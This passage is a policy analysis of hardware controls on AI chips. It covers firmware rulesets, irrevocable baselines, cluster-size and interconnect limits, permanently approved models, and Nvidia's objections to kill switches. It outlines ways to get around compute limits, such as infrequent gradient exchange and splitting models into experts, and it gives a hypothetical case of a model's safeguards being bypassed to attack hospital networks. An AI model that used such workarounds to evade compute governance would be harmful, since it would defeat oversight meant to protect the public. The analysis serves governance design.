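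This plan could add some safeguards over time. Research chips could send an advanced model only to chips that prove they have a later firmware version with new controls on how people use models. Owners could keep the old firmware, but they would have to update it to get the new models.

As algorithms improve, any permanent permission to train allows more capable models. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would achieve after four years what once took 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Under a loosening ratchet, which only lets the cap rise, the approvers could never lower it to compensate.

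### A baseline that no ruleset can remove

Aarne and Petrie compare a baseline ruleset to a bill of rights. For example, it would prevent the approvers from censoring small models everywhere. It would also make a ruleset's expiry less serious, so a government that refused to sign would have less bargaining power. States might also accept majority votes more readily, because a state that disliked a new ruleset could fall back on the baseline. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

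Petrie and Aarne suggest a fallback version of the rules that slows the chip but that nobody can revoke. They acknowledge that the right speed is hard to choose. If the fallback is too fast, the approvers lose most of their control, and if it is too slow, the chip is almost worthless to its owner. If each chip can do 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, as assumed earlier, a million chips running at 10% of full speed could finish a 10^25 FLOP training run in about three days. At 1%, they would need 29 days, but a single chip would be of little use to a hospital.

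A limit on cluster size avoids this problem because it lets each chip run at full speed but prevents large numbers of chips from working together. Each chip would have to confirm that it belonged to a small group with a slow connection to the outside. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a similar RAND idea called a "fixed set". Aarne and Petrie would set the limit at roughly the size criminals could build anyway from consumer chips, since blocking smaller clusters would achieve little.

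A permitted cluster of 64 chips could perform about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, just below the 10^24 cap in MIRI's draft treaty. After four years of the same algorithmic progress, that much computation would be equivalent to about 5 × 10^25 FLOP at the original efficiency. A permitted size that seems harmless in 2031 might therefore be too large by 2035, and nobody could reduce it.

The limit on outside connections could also become too weak. Ansari discusses a proposal to keep communication between chips below 1 gigabyte a second outside an authorised group, and notes that no chips today have such a limit built in. Suppose several clusters each have one link of that speed and want to train a 100-billion-parameter model together. Sending the model once, at two bytes per parameter, takes 200 seconds. If a training step takes ten seconds and the clusters must exchange results after every step,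 they will spend 95% of their time waiting. But researchers have developed methods that exchange results only once every few hundred steps. With one exchange every 500 steps, the clusters would spend only about 4% of their time waiting.

Owners could also divide a system into parts that hardly need to communicate. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a mixture-of-experts model, which is made of several networks that each handle some of the inputs. A chip training one of those networks cannot easily detect that the network is part of a larger model. They expect smaller parts to make the whole model less capable, so a limit would still help if it were designed with this workaround in mind from the start.

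The other kind of baseline allows particular workloads at any scale. Authorities would sign a specific model and its safeguards as safe, and every chip would always be able to run that combination. They could do the same for common scientific simulations. Petrie and colleagues note that if the authorities signed most popular models, most chips that serve the public might not need an operating licence at all. Owners would apply for one only to develop something new. If the licence service then failed, research would stop, but hospitals could keep using their approved models.

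### A model approved forever

Suppose that in 2031 all seven approvers permanently approve a model called M, which writes and repairs software. The permanent layer of each chip stores a hash of M and its safeguards, and runs anything that matches. By 2034, M is running on two million chips around the world. Researchers then discover an easy way around its safeguards that lets anyone use M to break into hospital networks.

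The approvers can sign a ruleset that bans M, but the permanent layer does not apply the ban. The emergency group can't stop M for the same reason. The licence issuer can stop renewing licences, but the chips then fall back on the baseline, which includes M.

Other people can still act, though more slowly and less completely:

- The developer can stop offering M from its own computers and publish a safer version, but it can't delete other people's copies.
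- Owners can switch to the safer version voluntarily. If 95% of the chips switch, 100,000 will still run M.
- Governments can order owners on their territory to stop, or seize the chips, if they know where they are.
- Chip makers can leave M's hash out of new chips. The old chips may remain a threat for as long as they work, because running M needs no more computing power in 2040 than it did in 2031.

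Requiring more signatures for the original approval would not have helped, because nobody knew about the danger. Petrie and colleagues warn that a model's full danger may become clear only long after its release, and that a state able to approve its own models permanently could undermine the whole international ruleset.

If M's approval can be revoked, the chip has to stop running M unless it keeps receiving fresh statements that the approval is still valid, because an owner could block a revocation like any other stop signal. The people who issue those statements can then stop M by withholding them, which is what the permanent approval was supposed to prevent. The chip receives nothing in either case, so it can't distinguish an owner blocking a revocation from approvers abusing their power.

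The designers can still choose how many approvers must withhold their signatures before M stops. If a statement needs *m* signatures from seven approvers, that number is 8 − *m*. The table uses the earlier assumption that an attacker has an independent 5% chance of controlling each approver.

| Signatures needed to keep M running | Refusals needed to stop M | Attacker can keep M running | Attacker can stop M |
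|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 7 | 30.2% | 1 in 1.3 billion |
| 2 of 7 | 6 | 4.4% | 1 in 9.6 million |
| 3 of 7 | 5 | 0.4% | 1 in 166,000 |

If M needs three signatures to keep running, any five governments can stop it, so the special approval gives owners no extra protection in a group where five can pass an ordinary rule. If M needs only one signature, it keeps running as long as a single government wants it to, and that might be the government whose own country's company sells it. Requiring two signatures looks like a sensible compromise, because stopping M would take six governments, the same number that the earlier scheme required for new firmware.

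Owners would lose some independence under any of these arrangements, because a long enough network failure would stop M in every hospital that used it, as it would with expiring licences.

Some countries might accept only a permanent approval. Dalrymple describes an agreement under which whoever first develops a powerful AI model must share it with the other parties, who could run it on their own chips but not retrain it. The developer could not take the model away. A country that relied on a rival's model would value that guarantee highly, but it would be worth much less if six other governments could end it. A permanent approval is easier to defend for a weather simulation than for a general-purpose AI model, because users are much less likely to find a dangerous new use for the simulation.

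### Nvidia's case against kill switches

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, Nvidia argues that nobody should be able to disable its chips remotely and calls such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its main argument is that good security uses several layers so that no single failure can shut a system down, whereas a kill switch creates a single point of failure. The company lists CT scanners and air-traffic radar among the systems that use its processors. It also compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

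The post's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read messages. In 1994, the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could evade this access by forging a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. His finding supports Nvidia's point about attackers and also shows the danger of fixing a security decision permanently in hardware.

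Nvidia had commercial reasons to make this case, though that doesn't make the security argument wrong. The post appeared in English and Chinese a week after the Chinese government had summoned the company over US proposals to track chips, according to BusinessWorld's *Nvidia reiterates its chips have no backdoors, urges US against location verification*.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act replied that location checks are not kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* explains that software could estimate a chip's position from the travel time of a signal, without reading the owner's data or slowing the chip. The fund says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the sentence it quotes says only that the bill may not be interpreted as *requiring* them. This reply also doesn't apply to enforced rulesets or expiring licences, which would let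 an outsider stop a chip.

Nvidia has since accepted location checks. It announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Mujtaba's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* reports that the company ruled out a kill switch in its location-tracking service. Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he had come to recognise that no company alone could stop smuggling (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

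A defender of enforced rulesets could reply that much of Nvidia's post concerns secret backdoors and controls held by a single party, while a flexHEG device would have a published design and need several governments' signatures. This is only a partial answer, because several signers can still depend on one web page, as the Bybit theft showed.

Nvidia's signing key is already a single point of failure, because anyone who stole it could sign firmware that disabled a chip. But owners can now decide whether to install an update, and an enforced ruleset would take that choice away. Nvidia is therefore right that forced updates would create a new danger.

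Dalrymple's requirements answer the Clipper comparison better than the parking brake comparison, because they would give the authority no way to read an owner's data but would, by design, let it prevent some computations. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic because it disrupts other work on the same system, and favours hardware that restricts AI only when necessary. Aarne and Petrie would keep enforcement off personal devices and limit it to specialised AI chips, which would exclude many of the machines on Nvidia's list.

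They also note that devices that only verify would give governments no new power to stop anyone's work. Owners would know what they were being asked to prove and could refuse an illegal demand. Such devices would avoid most of Nvidia's objection, but governments could not use them to stop work in an emergency.

For chips that do enforce rules, a baseline would provide the kind of layered protection that Nvidia recommends. An attacker who stole five of the seven private keys could block new training runs everywhere, but a hospital could still use its permanently approved model. If that model turned out to be as dangerous as M, the baseline would also let criminals keep using it.
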